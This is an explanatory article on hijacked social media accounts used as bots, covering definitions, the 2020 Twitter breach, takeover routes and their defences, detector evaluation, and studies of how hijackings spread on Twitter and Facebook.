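# Compromised accounts as social bots: how hijacked accounts of real people are used and detected

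## What is a compromised account, and when does it count as a bot?

A compromised or hijacked account is a social media account that a real person or organisation created and used, but that an outsider has gained full or partial control of. The outsider may type a few messages and leave, or may attach a program that posts, likes and follows for weeks. In the second case the account functions as a social bot, meaning an account whose activity comes wholly or partly from software, but its posts appear under the owner's name and in front of the owner's friends. Most of what researchers know about such accounts comes from Twitter (now X) between 2010 and 2022.

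### What makes an account a social bot

"Bot" has no settled meaning. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, gathered eighteen academic definitions published between 2016 and 2024, found none of them complete, and proposed their own. They define a bot as an automated account that carries out "a series of mechanics" on a platform, such as creating, distributing or collecting content, and forming or dissolving relationships with other users. A bot doesn't have to do all of these, and it can serve any purpose. Programs that post public health notices and programs that push disinformation are both bots under this definition.

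It is less clear how much automation an account needs to count as a bot. *Exploring social bots* (2024) requires only that an account be "automated enough" to produce content or interact with other accounts, and *Social Bots* (2017) includes accounts that a person partly steers. Neither gives a numerical threshold. Some definitions also require a social bot to pass for a person. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reserves the term for bots that imitate human behaviour to a large degree, and distinguishes them from spam bots that merely send many messages. Hijacked accounts fit this distinction poorly, because a real person made the convincing profile but the program now in control may post only links. The wider definition, in which any account with partly automated activity can be a social bot, suits them better.

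Automation is also harder to detect than it was when most of this literature appeared. Older bots followed fixed scripts and rules. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes how bots that use large language models can write personal, human-sounding posts that fit the conversation. Repetitive wording is therefore no longer a reliable sign of automation.

### Fake accounts and compromised accounts

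A fake account, or Sybil, is created under a false identity, often as part of a large set. Alharbi, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media Identity Deception Detection*, note that registration usually takes little more than a valid email address, and they cite researchers who bought 1,000 Twitter bot accounts for $57. People can also run fake accounts by hand, and many do, for instance to get around a ban or to support their own side in an argument. A purpose-built bot is an account that its operator created for software to run. It may be fake, but not if it is openly automated, as some news and weather accounts are.

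*Sneak into Devil's Colony* (2018) reports that Facebook's terms treat a legitimate account as compromised once anyone other than its authorised owner gets into it. This definition is broad enough to include an account whose intruder reads private messages but never posts, even though followers would notice no difference and the account would show no bot-like behaviour.

A compromised account also differs from a fake one in that the compromise starts partway through the account's life and can end. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2018) describes the usual sequence: a user registers and develops normal habits, an attack succeeds, the attacker may begin to misuse the account, the provider shuts the attacker out, and the owner's normal pattern returns. The takeover lasts from the successful attack until the provider intervenes. A fake account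 has no honest owner to return to, even if its operator makes its behaviour look normal.

Purpose-built bots tend to be newer and have smaller networks, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found for the bots in its sample, while a compromised account keeps the history and friendships its owner built.

### Who created it, and who runs it now

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating who created an account with who or what operates it now. Ng and Carley collected several definitions of a bot, including one from 2020 in which malicious actors create the accounts and algorithms control them. Taken literally, this definition excludes every hijacked account, even one run entirely by a program. Other writers make the opposite mistake. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) reports that some use "bot" for compromised accounts put to malicious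 use, without specifying whether software is involved. The same review records a narrower term, "socialbots", for bots that control either the adversary's own accounts or hijacked ones, which keeps origin and operation separate.

When Ng and Carley break the existing definitions into components, they come up with automation, mimicry, content creation, distribution, communication and relationships. Nothing on that list concerns who opened the account. That seems right. Whether an account is a bot depends on how it operates now, and whether it is compromised depends on who is entitled to operate it. The answers can combine in any way:

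| Created by | Controlled now by | Run by hand | Run by software | Run by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real user | The owner | Ordinary account | Account that its owner has automated | Owner who writes some posts and schedules others |
| A real user | An outsider, wholly or partly | Compromised account, but no bot | **Compromised bot** | **Compromised bot**, sometimes with the owner still typing |
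| An operator | The operator | Hand-run fake account | Purpose-built bot | Purpose-built bot with a person stepping in |

One group of accounts is hard to classify. Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2014), in *A Categorization Scheme for Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, sort the accounts that bots use by where they came from. Besides compromised accounts and "fraudulent" ones created only for attacks, they list "creepers", which are accounts whose real owners agree to lend or sell them, for instance to advertisers who pay for tweets. Like a hijacked account, a creeper has a genuine history but also contains a stranger's messages. The only difference is that the creeper's owner consented, which can't be seen from the posts.

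Researchers call the accounts in the right-hand column cyborgs, meaning that a person sometimes controls them and software operates them at other times. Rodič notes that detectors may therefore label such an account a bot in one period and a human in another. A hijacked account can look the same from outside, but it mixes posts from two unrelated parties with different aims, whereas a cyborg's manual and automated posts usually serve one operator.

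### The Twitter hijacking of July 2020

As far as anyone has shown, the best-known mass hijacking of social media accounts was run by hand. On 15 July 2020 the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Apple and others began promoting a bitcoin scam. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the intruders telephoned a small number of employees and tricked them into giving up their credentials. Some of those employees had no access to the account management tools, so the intruders used the first credentials to look around Twitter's internal systems and work out whom to call next. Once they had access to the support tools, they could reset an account's password, log in as its owner and tweet.

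According to Twitter, the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private message inboxes of 36, and downloaded the stored data of seven, though people often say that all 130 posted the scam. Not all of the targets were famous. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, which summarises an investigation by the New York Department of Financial Services, says the intruders first took accounts with short, sought-after usernames, which they discussed selling. They then moved on to cryptocurrency traders and exchanges, and finally to celebrities and large companies with millions of followers. The operation lasted about 24 hours from the first telephone call and brought in roughly $118,000 in bitcoin.

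All 45 of those accounts were compromised by any definition, but calling them bots is much harder to defend. Twitter's description says that intruders logged in and sent tweets, and doesn't mention posting software. Some accounts sent the same scam message several times, which could have been automation or a person copying and pasting. The posting stopped within hours because Twitter blocked many accounts from tweeting while it regained control. If the intruders had connected a script to the same 45 accounts and left it running unnoticed for a month, the accounts would have become compromised bots, even though the break-in was the same.

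### Full control, shared control and control through an app

In July 2020 the intruders changed the email addresses and passwords on the accounts they used, so the owners could not get back in until Twitter helped them. While an intruder has full control like this, all of the account's activity is the intruder's.

Under shared control, the owner can still log in and keeps using the account as usual, while the outsider also posts. Alharbi and colleagues call an account "compromised" when the outsider has partial control and "hijacked" when the outsider has full control, but many other writers treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction matters a good deal for detection. Under shared control, a spam link may appear between two of the owner's holiday photographs, so no single date separates the owner's posts from the intruder's, as it does after a full takeover.

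An outsider can also act through an app that the owner has authorised. Platforms let people connect other programs to their accounts, for example to schedule posts or count followers, usually through a standard called OAuth. When the owner approves a program, the platform issues it a token (a long string that works as a limited key), which the program presents whenever it acts on the account. The program never receives the password and typically cannot change it, so the owner stays logged in and may suspect nothing. Changing the password, which most people would try first, does not necessarily cancel the token.

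A flaw in one app can expose every account connected to it. Alharbi and colleagues list a case from March 2017 in which an attacker exploited a flaw in TwitterCounter, an outside application, to post from the accounts of Amnesty International, Forbes and other prominent organisations. App access is the arrangement closest to ordinary bot operation, because its purpose is to let software act on an account.

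### A stolen account is different from a stolen identity

Someone can also impersonate a person without accessing their account, by copying the name, photograph and biography from a public profile to a new account, on the same platform or on one the victim has never joined. Alharbi and colleagues call this identity cloning. They give the example of Jessica Rychly, whose picture, location and biographical details appeared on a fake Twitter account, separate from her own, that retweeted pornography and cryptocurrency advertisements.

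Such a clone belongs in the bottom row of the table, with the fake accounts. It has a real person's face but no old posts, and its only friends are people who accept its requests. A platform can simply delete a clone, whereas deleting a hijacked account punishes the victim. Alharbi and colleagues file compromised accounts under "identity theft", which is confusing because most people would probably apply that phrase to the clone.

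### How to judge a detector

A detector is a program that classifies accounts or individual posts as suspicious or not. It produces a false positive when it flags something legitimate, and a false negative, or miss, when it fails to flag a real case. For compromised accounts, a false positive may lock an innocent person out, and a miss lets the intruder keep posting.

Researchers summarise these errors with two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are compromised, and recall is the share of compromised accounts that the detector flags. Flagging every account gives perfect recall but very low precision, and flagging only one obvious case gives the reverse.

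Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are compromised, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Recall is 90%, but 1% of the other 99,900 accounts is 999, so only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right and precision is about 8%. With the same error rates, precision would be about 96% if the target were as common as the bots in Ng and Carley's data, where software labelled about 20% of users as bots. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless in the first case, because a program that never flagged anyone would score 99.9%.

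Most detectors produce a score and leave the user to choose a cut-off. Botometer, for years the standard tool for Twitter, computed a bot score from more than 1,000 features of an account. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026), which used Botometer's scale of 1 to 5, notes that earlier studies set the cut-off anywhere from 2.5 to 4. A lower cut-off produces more false positives and a higher one more misses, so the study repeated its calculations at every tenth of a point in that range. About a third of its 96,836 accounts had no score, mostly because they had been suspended or no longer existed, and these may well include the worst offenders.

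To avoid depending on one cut-off, many papers report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Botometer's fourth version reached 0.99 in testing, but *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cautions that it still mistakes some humans for bots and some bots for humans, at rates that depend on the training data. Rodič describes a test of four bot detectors on twenty public datasets in which they did well on the data they were developed on and worse on the rest. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on another. Since Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023, Botometer has worked only on historical data.

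All of these measures need correct labels to compare against. One label is enough for a purpose-built bot, but the correct label for a hijacked account might be "human" in March, "bot" in April and "human" again in May, so whoever builds the test has to know when the hijacking began and ended.

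## How do hijacked accounts differ from accounts built as bots?

Spammers who need many social media accounts can register new ones or break into other people's. Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) compared the two kinds of account on Twitter in *Consequences of Connectivity*, using 8.7 billion tweets that 168 million users posted between January and October 2013.

Researchers grouped tweets that shared a link or had nearly the same wording, and kept groups with at least 2,000 users. A month after collection ended, they looked up a sample of tweets and users from each group. If Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, the group probably consisted of "fraudulent" accounts, created to send spam. If the accounts were still there but many of the tweets were gone, hijackers had probably posted from real people's accounts, and the owners or Twitter had later deleted the tweets. A classifier trained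 on 1,699 hand-labelled groups sorted the rest. The fraudulent accounts are close to purpose-built bots, although nobody checked whether software ran each one.

| | Accounts created for spam | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Age when first observed | Half were under a month old | Median 1.5 years |
| Followers | Half had fewer than 10 | Median 100 |
| Accounts followed | 80% followed fewer than 10 | Median 58 |
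| Spam posted through the web and mobile sites | 94% | 30% |

### What a history and an audience are worth

Account age is a simple test for purpose-built bots, since many of them are only weeks old. It doesn't help identify hijacked accounts, which in this data were as old as other accounts. Some operators also leave new accounts idle for a while before using them, which weakens the test further. But an older account's history can help a detector. It can compare a strange new post with eighteen months of the owner's posts, whereas a bot that has sent spam since its first day has no history of other behaviour for comparison.

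Many hijacked accounts have little posting history to compare. Half had posted fewer than 200 times, while the median for other legitimate users was 1,000. The typical victim was a fairly casual user, although hijackers also took over accounts with thousands of followers.

Operators probably hijack accounts mainly for their followers. *@spam* (Grier, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) examined click counts for 245,000 spam links on Twitter. Almost 98% of the links got no clicks, and among the rest, clicks rose with the number of followers (a correlation of 0.74). Purpose-built bots rarely gain a following. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, a 2011 study of 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months, found that fewer than 9% had formed social relationships, which it attributes to how quickly Twitter removed them.

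The last row of the table shows that hijacked accounts sent 70% of their spam through outside applications, more than 9,900 of them, although one might expect purpose-built accounts to be the ones using special software. This is consistent with control through an authorised app, but either the victim or a criminal with the password could have approved it, and Thomas and colleagues couldn't tell which had happened. In both cases, posts from an app the owner has never used before are a clue that the account may have been hijacked.

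### Cost and lifetime

Purpose-built accounts are cheap. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), researchers bought Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. According to SC Magazine, they paid just under $5,000 for more than 120,000 accounts, or about four cents each. Twitter then suspended more than 95% of the suspect accounts.

Hijacking an account takes more work than creating one, because the operator needs a phishing page, malware or a guessed password, and the owner may take the account back. Yan Chen, who worked on an early study of Facebook spam, expected attackers mostly to create new accounts but found that they mostly hijacked existing ones. Chen says in UC Santa Barbara's *Prof. Ben Zhao Is Scrutinizing Facebook Spam* that hijacking "may be harder than creating new accounts", but that spam is more effective when it goes to real friends.

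The evidence that hijacked accounts also stay in use for longer is poor. Of the spam accounts that Twitter caught in the 2011 study, it suspended 77% within a day of their first tweet. Among the hijacked accounts of 2013, 60% posted spam on only one date and 90% on fewer than five. Both figures are incomplete measures of an account's lifetime, because the 2011 figure leaves out bots that Twitter never caught and the 2013 figure leaves out any time during which an intruder held a password without using it. Going by these figures, both kinds of account were useful for days rather than months.

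Suspension ends a purpose-built bot and costs its operator four cents, but when a takeover ends, the hijacked account goes back to its owner, who may give up on it. Among victims, 21% never tweeted again after their last spam tweet, compared with 3% of a random sample of users, and 57% lost followers, compared with 18% of the random sample. These are only correlations, and some of the victims may already have been losing interest in Twitter.

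### Two populations among suspended accounts

In *If It Looks Like a Spammer and Behaves Like a Spammer*, Almaatouq, Shmueli and colleagues (2016) tried to find hijacked accounts without looking for a takeover. They collected 113.6 million tweets from 30.4 million Twitter users between 5 March and 2 April 2013. They later checked which accounts no longer existed or were suspended, and treated all of these, just over 7%, as spammers.

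When they plotted how many tweets, followers and favourites the spammers had, the graphs tended to have two humps, which was less evident for ordinary users. Two humps suggest a mixture of two populations. To separate them, the study used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as if they came from several overlapping bell curves. With two curves and one measurement x, the model is

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²), with w₁ + w₂ = 1,

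where each N is a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², and w is the share of accounts that belong to it. Fitting the model means finding the centres, widths and shares that make the observed data most probable. Each account then goes to the curve that most plausibly produced it.

Adding more curves always improves the fit, so the study used the Bayesian information criterion to decide how many to include. The criterion is −2 ln P + k ln N, where P is the probability of the data under the model, k is the number of adjustable quantities and N is now the number of observations. A lower score is better. An extra curve lowers the first term but raises the second, so it is worth adding only if the first term falls by more than the second rises. Two curves gave the lowest score.

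The two groups of spammers looked very different:

| | Ordinary accounts | First spam group | Second spam group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the default profile settings | 22% | 76% | 36% |
| Kept the default picture | 1.3% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Had a biography | 83.6% | 60% | 84.7% |
| Had a link in the profile | 29% | 4% | 20% |

Half of the first group had fewer than 29 tweets, and almost half had no followers. The typical account in the second group had tweeted around 2,000 times, about the same as the typical ordinary user. To explain this, Almaatouq and colleagues hypothesize that the first group consists of accounts created for spam and the second mainly of hijacked accounts, whose owners had chosen the pictures and written the biographies.

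That is plausible, but the study doesn't show it. Nobody observed an account changing hands, and one month of tweets was too little to establish how most of these people normally behaved. The resemblance in tweet counts is also partly a result of the method, because tweet count was one of the measurements the model used to split the groups.

A bigger problem is that the second group may include accounts that were never hijacked. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that their "spammers" may include people who closed their own accounts that month. Such people would have ordinary pictures, biographies and tweet counts, as the hypothesis predicts for hijacking victims. So would real users whom Twitter suspended for spam they had posted themselves. The group would also leave out many actual victims, since the hijacked users in *Consequences of Connectivity* typically lost a few tweets but kept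 their accounts.

One result even suggests the opposite. The study mapped who mentioned whom and measured how often an account linked people who did not otherwise mention each other. A hijacked account that writes to its owner's real friends should score low, because friends tend to mention one another. But the supposedly hijacked group averaged 0.096 and the supposedly fake group only 0.014. Almaatouq and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. They suggest that the fake accounts scored low because they intruded on existing conversations. About half of those accounts' tweets mentioned someone, and only 1.2% of the mentions were returned. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the supposedly hijacked accounts' contacts looked so little like a circle of friends.

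The 2016 study is good evidence that Twitter's suspended accounts were of at least two types, one of which is hard to tell from ordinary users, but it is weak evidence of how many of them had been stolen.

### How much spam came from hijacked accounts?

Better evidence comes from studies that started with spam and traced it to the accounts that sent it. The earliest large one is *Detecting and Characterizing Social Spam Campaigns* (2010). In the spring of 2009, Gao, Hu and colleagues collected 187 million messages that people had left on the "walls" (public profile pages) of 3.5 million Facebook users since January 2008. They grouped messages that had similar text or led to the same web address, then selected the groups with at least five senders and a median gap between messages of under 90 minutes. After checking the links against blacklists and other evidence, they identified about 200,000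 malicious posts from some 57,000 accounts.

Gao and colleagues reported that more than 97% of the malicious accounts were hijacked, based on 200 accounts that they picked at random and read by hand. In 194 cases, the owner's friends had written about parties, college and other shared events, which suggested that the account belonged to a real person. One account looked fake, and five were in languages that the team couldn't reliably translate. They call the sample unrepresentative, and all of it came from the regional networks they had crawled.

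A more cautious estimate is that at most a fifth of the malicious accounts were fake. Fewer than 20% had posted nothing but spam, and the estimate assumes that fake accounts never post anything innocent. Hijacked accounts had an advantage on Facebook because a fake account had to make friends before it could write on their walls. The takeovers were brief, with about 80% of the accounts sending all their malicious posts within an hour. UC Santa Barbara also reports Facebook's response that only about 0.1% of the wall posts in the study were spam.

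On Twitter a stranger could reach anyone by mentioning them, so fake accounts might have done better there. Grier and colleagues gathered more than 200 million tweets with links in January and February 2010 and followed 25 million of the links. *@spam* reports that 8% led to sites on popular blacklists. To sort the senders, the team looked for two signs of automation. They checked whether an account's tweets bunched at particular seconds of the minute or hour, as happens when a program posts on a timer, and whether the account kept posting the same text or link. Most senders showed neither sign, and the team concluded that up to 80% of them were victims of hijacking.

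That inference has a gap. Passing the tests means that an account as a whole didn't look automated, and a purpose-built bot with random timing and varied text would pass too, so "up to" is the right wording. There was also direct evidence of hijacking. The team typed the password of a decoy account into a phishing site that spammers were advertising on Twitter, and the account soon began advertising phishing and other scams. More than 20,000 other users had tweeted the same links. In 22% of the spamming accounts, some of the spam came from an application that the account never used for anything else.

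Thomas, Li and colleagues made a third estimate from the much larger 2013 dataset. They counted 13.9 million hijacked accounts and 4.7 million fraudulent ones, so about 75% of the spamming accounts had a real owner. The hijacked accounts sent 65% of the spam tweets. The labels slightly undercount hijacked accounts, since any account that Twitter suspended counted as fraudulent even if someone had stolen it. However, the method also missed every spam operation with fewer than 2,000 users.

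The three studies used different methods and all found that most spammers were using other people's accounts. That was probably true of spam with links on Facebook and Twitter between 2008 and 2013. We can't assume the same of political bots, or of platforms in 2026, which have had more than a decade to change their login checks and spam filters.

### Is a hijacked account a kind of bot?

Researchers who study automation tend to treat hijacked accounts as a type of bot, and the term "socialbot" covers both. The best argument for this is that audiences see the same content either way. Counting only purpose-built accounts in 2013 would have missed about two thirds of the spam tweets in the large campaigns. But if hijacked accounts are counted without evidence that software ran them, the total would include cases like the bitcoin scam of July 2020.

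Researchers who study spam usually treat hijacked accounts and fraudulent ones as separate classes. The best reason to do so is that platforms have to respond to them differently. A platform can delete a purpose-built bot without harming anyone, but it has to warn a hijacked account's owner, lock the intruder out and hand the account back. Better checks at registration would also stop only the purpose-built bots, because hijacked accounts were registered by real people.

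Platforms' own notices focus on who controls an account. Twitter's statement on the July 2020 hack covers the targeted accounts and restoring their owners' access, and Facebook's terms define a compromised account by who has gained access to it. Academic bot taxonomies, such as Ng and Carley's, mostly classify bots by what the software does.

Compromise can also be seen as a temporary state of an account. In the 2013 data, the median hijacked account was a year and a half old and the median takeover lasted one day. An account with both of those values would have spent about 0.2% of its life as a spammer, so the label "bot" would be wrong for nearly all of its history. On Facebook, about 80% of the malicious accounts had also posted ordinary messages, so any single label for one of them would be wrong for part of its history.

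This last view fits the evidence best and is compatible with the others, since the account may be a bot during the takeover and its owner is a victim throughout. However, it requires knowing when the takeover began and ended, which a classifier that checks an account only once can't determine. Some takeovers also never end, because the owner has given up on the account or stopped looking at it.

### Bought, rented and repurposed accounts

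People also buy and sell accounts. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, followed eleven public marketplaces from February to June 2024 and found 38,253 accounts for sale. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram and more than $750 for TikTok or YouTube. Among X accounts listed with a follower count, the median was about 3,000 followers. An X account with an audience therefore cost hundreds of times as much as the bare accounts of 2013, but the price is still trivial for anyone running a serious scam.

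Beluri and colleagues mention compromised accounts as part of the account trade but don't say how many there were. More than 70% of the profiles they could date were less than three and a half years old, which fits accounts that somebody grew for sale. But 116 listings advertised real users' accounts with activity, and some offered the original email address. That address would help a buyer who worried about a previous owner recovering the account, whether the owner had sold it or lost it to a thief.

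Only 11,457 of the listings showed which profile was for sale. When the team looked those profiles up, 2,259 (19.71%) were no longer active. Beluri and colleagues call this the platforms' "blocking efficacy", but it is better to read it as an upper limit on the share the platforms had blocked, because a "not found" response on X can also mean that the owner deleted the account or changed its username. Changing the username is one of the first things a buyer might do. The inactive share ranged from 48% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram to 19% on X and about 5% on Facebook and YouTube. More than half of the profiles checked were YouTube channels, which lowers the overall figure.

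An account that its owner willingly sells has not been hijacked, even if the buyer turns it into a bot. For example, a teenager might build up a page of jokes and sell it to someone who uses a program to promote cryptocurrency on it. A takeover detector might well flag the abrupt change of subject, timing and software. That would be a false positive, but the alert would probably still be useful to the platform, whose rules forbid such sales.

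Rented accounts are harder to classify. Mitter and colleagues describe "creepers", accounts whose owners agree to carry other people's messages. But *Poultry Markets*, a 2012 paper on the Twitter underground, describes "account markets" whose operators used hijacked accounts to inflate customers' follower numbers and send promotional tweets. The customers were in effect renting accounts without the owners' consent. A company that paid for promotion might not know whether willing users or victims were sending it.

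Even the owner's consent can be partial. *Poultry Markets* counts an account as compromised if someone tricked the user into authorising a rogue application and then used the account to break Twitter's rules. Some of the apparent victims in the 2013 data may have knowingly given an outsider access by joining schemes that promised free followers, though they presumably didn't want to advertise diet pills to their friends. Whether they were victims or customers depends on what they understood when they authorised the app, and neither their tweets nor the app's permissions show that.

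## How are accounts taken over, and how does it spread?

To post from someone else's account, an intruder usually needs the owner's password, a copy of a session that is already logged in, or an app that the owner has authorised. These are the main ways of getting them:

| Route | What the intruder gets | Would the owner notice? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reused from a breached site | Usually full control | Often not until strange posts or a login alert appear | A different password for each site, two-factor login, passkeys |
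| Phishing | Usually full control | Sometimes, if the fake page looked wrong | Passkeys, and in some cases two-factor login |
| Password-stealing malware | Full control, often of several accounts at once | Rarely | Removing the malware, then logging out everywhere and changing passwords |
| Authorised app | Whatever the owner allowed, often posting and following | Rarely, because the owner's login still works | Revoking the app's access |

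### Why some protections fail

Criminals can steal millions of email addresses and passwords from a company's database, which they try on other sites. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that 43% of users reused passwords. Criminals also guess weak passwords, and one such attack on GitHub, a site for programmers, came from 40,000 internet addresses. Two-factor login defeats most of these attempts because the site asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

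In phishing, the victim types the password into a fake login page, often after following a link in a friend's message. A two-factor code is weaker protection against phishing, since the thief can collect the code through the same page and use it before it expires. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the owner's phone or computer, and the owner unlocks it with a PIN or a face scan. Muncaster (2026), in *Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits*, explains that a passkey leaves no password to guess or steal and is tied to the legitimate website. But if the site still accepts the old password, a thief can use that instead.

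Malware can copy the passwords saved in a browser along with its session cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a browser that has already logged in. An intruder with a working cookie can skip the login page, so a second factor or passkey may not help. Victims often can't say where the malware came from. The Office for National Statistics found that people in England and Wales blamed an email, attachment or link for 36% of virus infections in the year to March 2025, and said that these were not the cause of 51%.

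An attacker can take over an account through an app the owner has authorised, without stealing the login. The owner logs in normally and grants the app permission, so even a passkey does not prevent this. Influence campaigns have used some of the same routes as spammers, including a free-follower scheme in Turkey and leaked credentials on Bluesky.

Attackers can also use account protections as bait. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes how fake requests to set up a passkey tricked people into authorising an attacker's access and registering a login method that the attacker controlled. People mostly use Microsoft 365 accounts for work email and documents, but a similar trick would probably work on a social network.

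### How common are takeovers now?

The most specific recent figure comes from *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026), which surveyed 10,593 adult internet users from May to July 2025. In the year before the survey, 4.1% said someone had hacked into their social media or network account, and 3.3% said someone had set up a fake profile in their name.

Pew Research Center's *Internet Topline* (2025) gives a higher figure for the United States, but it covers more kinds of account. Of 9,397 adults surveyed in April 2025, 8% said that someone had taken over or accessed one of their online accounts in the past 12 months, and another 21% said it had happened earlier. These figures include email, bank and payment accounts, so the 12-month figure for social media alone is at most 8%.

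The estimate for England and Wales is far lower than the 41 victims per 1,000 people found by the Australian survey. The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 564,000 incidents of unauthorised access to personal information in the year to March 2025. In 26% of them, the offender got in through a social media account or messaging app. That is about 147,000 incidents, or roughly 3 for every 1,000 people aged 16 and over.

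It's unlikely that Australians are more than ten times as exposed. The Australian survey drew on online panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for rewards. Voce and Morgan weighted the results to correct for heavy internet use, but the respondents may still differ from the public in other ways. They were also asked whether specific events had happened to them, which may prompt people to mention incidents they wouldn't think of as crimes. Respondents to the British survey are mainly interviewed face to face about crime, and some victims may not think a hacked Instagram account worth mentioning. The true figure for both countries could plausibly be anywhere between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred adults a year.

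It is also unclear whether takeovers are becoming more common, though UK police figures suggest a steep rise. Action Fraud's *Over 35,000 account hackings reported in 2024* (2025) gives 22,530 reports of social media and email hacking in 2023 and 35,434 in 2024. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* gives 44,355 reports for the year to March 2026, but this figure also includes other online accounts. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £6.3 million, but 92% of reports involving a loss came in the second half of that year, as a new reporting service replaced Action Fraud. Police attribute much of the increase to that change.

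Surveys avoid this problem because they include victims who never report the crime. In Australia, just over one in ten cybercrime victims went to the police or the national reporting service. In the British survey, unauthorised access fell by 36% in the year to March 2025, but the Office for National Statistics later reported a rise of 29%, to 689,000 incidents, in the year to June 2026. Computer misuse as a whole, which also includes viruses, was still less than half its level in the year to March 2017.

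In *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find about 4 million requests for help posted from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 642,000 concerned a suspected compromise of an account or device. That share stayed between 15% and 17% throughout, and the forums for Instagram and Facebook were among the ten busiest. So the problem has persisted, although the posts describe suspected compromises, not confirmed ones.

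None of these sources records whether the intruder used software, so we can't use them to count compromised bots. Some intruders weren't running any kind of operation. The Australian survey groups hacked accounts with fake profiles and deepfakes as impersonation, and only 47% of those incidents involved a stranger. Others involved people the victim knew, such as former partners.

### Tracing outbreaks on Twitter in 2013

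The fullest account of how takeovers spread is still the 2014 study by Thomas and colleagues, which sorted groups of similar tweets into hijackings, fraud and memes, though its results describe Twitter in 2013.

The grouping had to cope with spammers who varied their wording. One scam, for example, sent the same boast about earning money from surveys with a different dollar amount each time. The researchers removed links, names, digits and punctuation from each tweet, then listed every run of three letters in what remained. They measured the similarity of two lists, A and B, with the Jaccard coefficient:

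J(A, B) = (number of runs in both lists) ÷ (number of runs in either list)

Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The target for a match was 0.8. Comparing every pair among billions of tweets would have taken too long, so the researchers used minhashing. A formula turned each three-letter run into a number, and the program kept only the seven smallest numbers for each tweet. It then grouped tweets with the same seven numbers, because near-identical texts are likely to share them.

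They then merged groups whose users largely overlapped, which left 16,206 groups with at least 2,000 users each. The classifier labelled 10,792 as harmless memes, 2,753 as spam from fraudulent accounts and 2,661 as outbreaks of hijacking. The best clues for finding outbreaks were the share of deleted tweets and the number of languages in users' profiles. The number of languages presumably helped because a hijacker can post the same English advertisement from the accounts of people who speak Turkish, Japanese or Spanish.

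The classifier agreed with the researchers' labels 99.4% of the time, but those labels were judgements about groups of tweets, and nobody asked the account owners whether they had lost control of their accounts. The classifier also tended to label ambiguous groups as memes, which would make the count of victims too low.

The 13.9 million victims were about 8% of the users in the data. They were presumably a smaller share of all Twitter users, because the data included only accounts that posted links, and hijackers posted links from their victims' accounts.

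### Did takeovers spread between friends?

In 88% of the outbreaks, at least some victims followed one another. This is weak evidence of contagion in groups this large, because a few such links can occur by chance. If each user had 100 followers, 2,000 accounts picked at random from 168 million would contain about two.

On average, 56% of the victims in these outbreaks were connected to another victim, compared with well under 1% expected among 2,000 accounts picked at random. The 56% is probably too low, because the researchers received only about 61% of tweets containing links and so missed some victims. They used retweets to estimate the effect. If people retweet only what they see from accounts they follow, every retweeter should be connected to another, but only 76% were in the sample. Dividing 56% by 76% gives a corrected estimate of 74%.

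Thomas and colleagues then measured how a user's risk changed with the number of hijacked accounts they followed. For each outbreak, they calculated

p(i | k) = (users hijacked after k of the accounts they followed) ÷ (all users who followed k accounts hijacked before them)

and averaged the results, giving every outbreak equal weight. The risk was about 0.1% for users with one hijacked neighbour and 1% for users with 20, or ten times as high. It then levelled off. Memes spread in almost the same way at first.

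Seeing more bad links could account for the whole increase in risk among users with more hijacked neighbours, even if each neighbour is equally persuasive. If each one independently gave a user a 0.1% chance of falling for a link, 20 of them would give a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of falling for at least one. The observed figure is only 1%, so the data don't quite support the paper's description of a contagion that grows more virulent as more neighbours fall victim.

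Connected accounts can also be taken over without the attack spreading between them on Twitter. Friends tend to use the same websites, so one stolen database may contain passwords for many of them. A phishing email could spread through people's address books and produce a similar pattern on Twitter. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say they can't be certain that most takeovers spread within Twitter.

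The takeovers may also have created some of the links. Of the 2,661 outbreaks, 779 were schemes that promised people more followers, and some of these schemes made members' accounts follow other members. The researchers collected the follower lists one to eleven months after the tweets, so two victims who followed each other by then may have been strangers when they signed up.

Even so, contagion probably explains a large share of the outbreaks. Hijacked Twitter accounts advertised phishing, as Grier and colleagues' decoy account did in 2010. UK police still see something similar. Greenberg's *Renewed Warnings As Social Media and Email Fraud Skyrockets* lists "on-platform chain hacking" among the methods Action Fraud identified, alongside phishing and leaked passwords.

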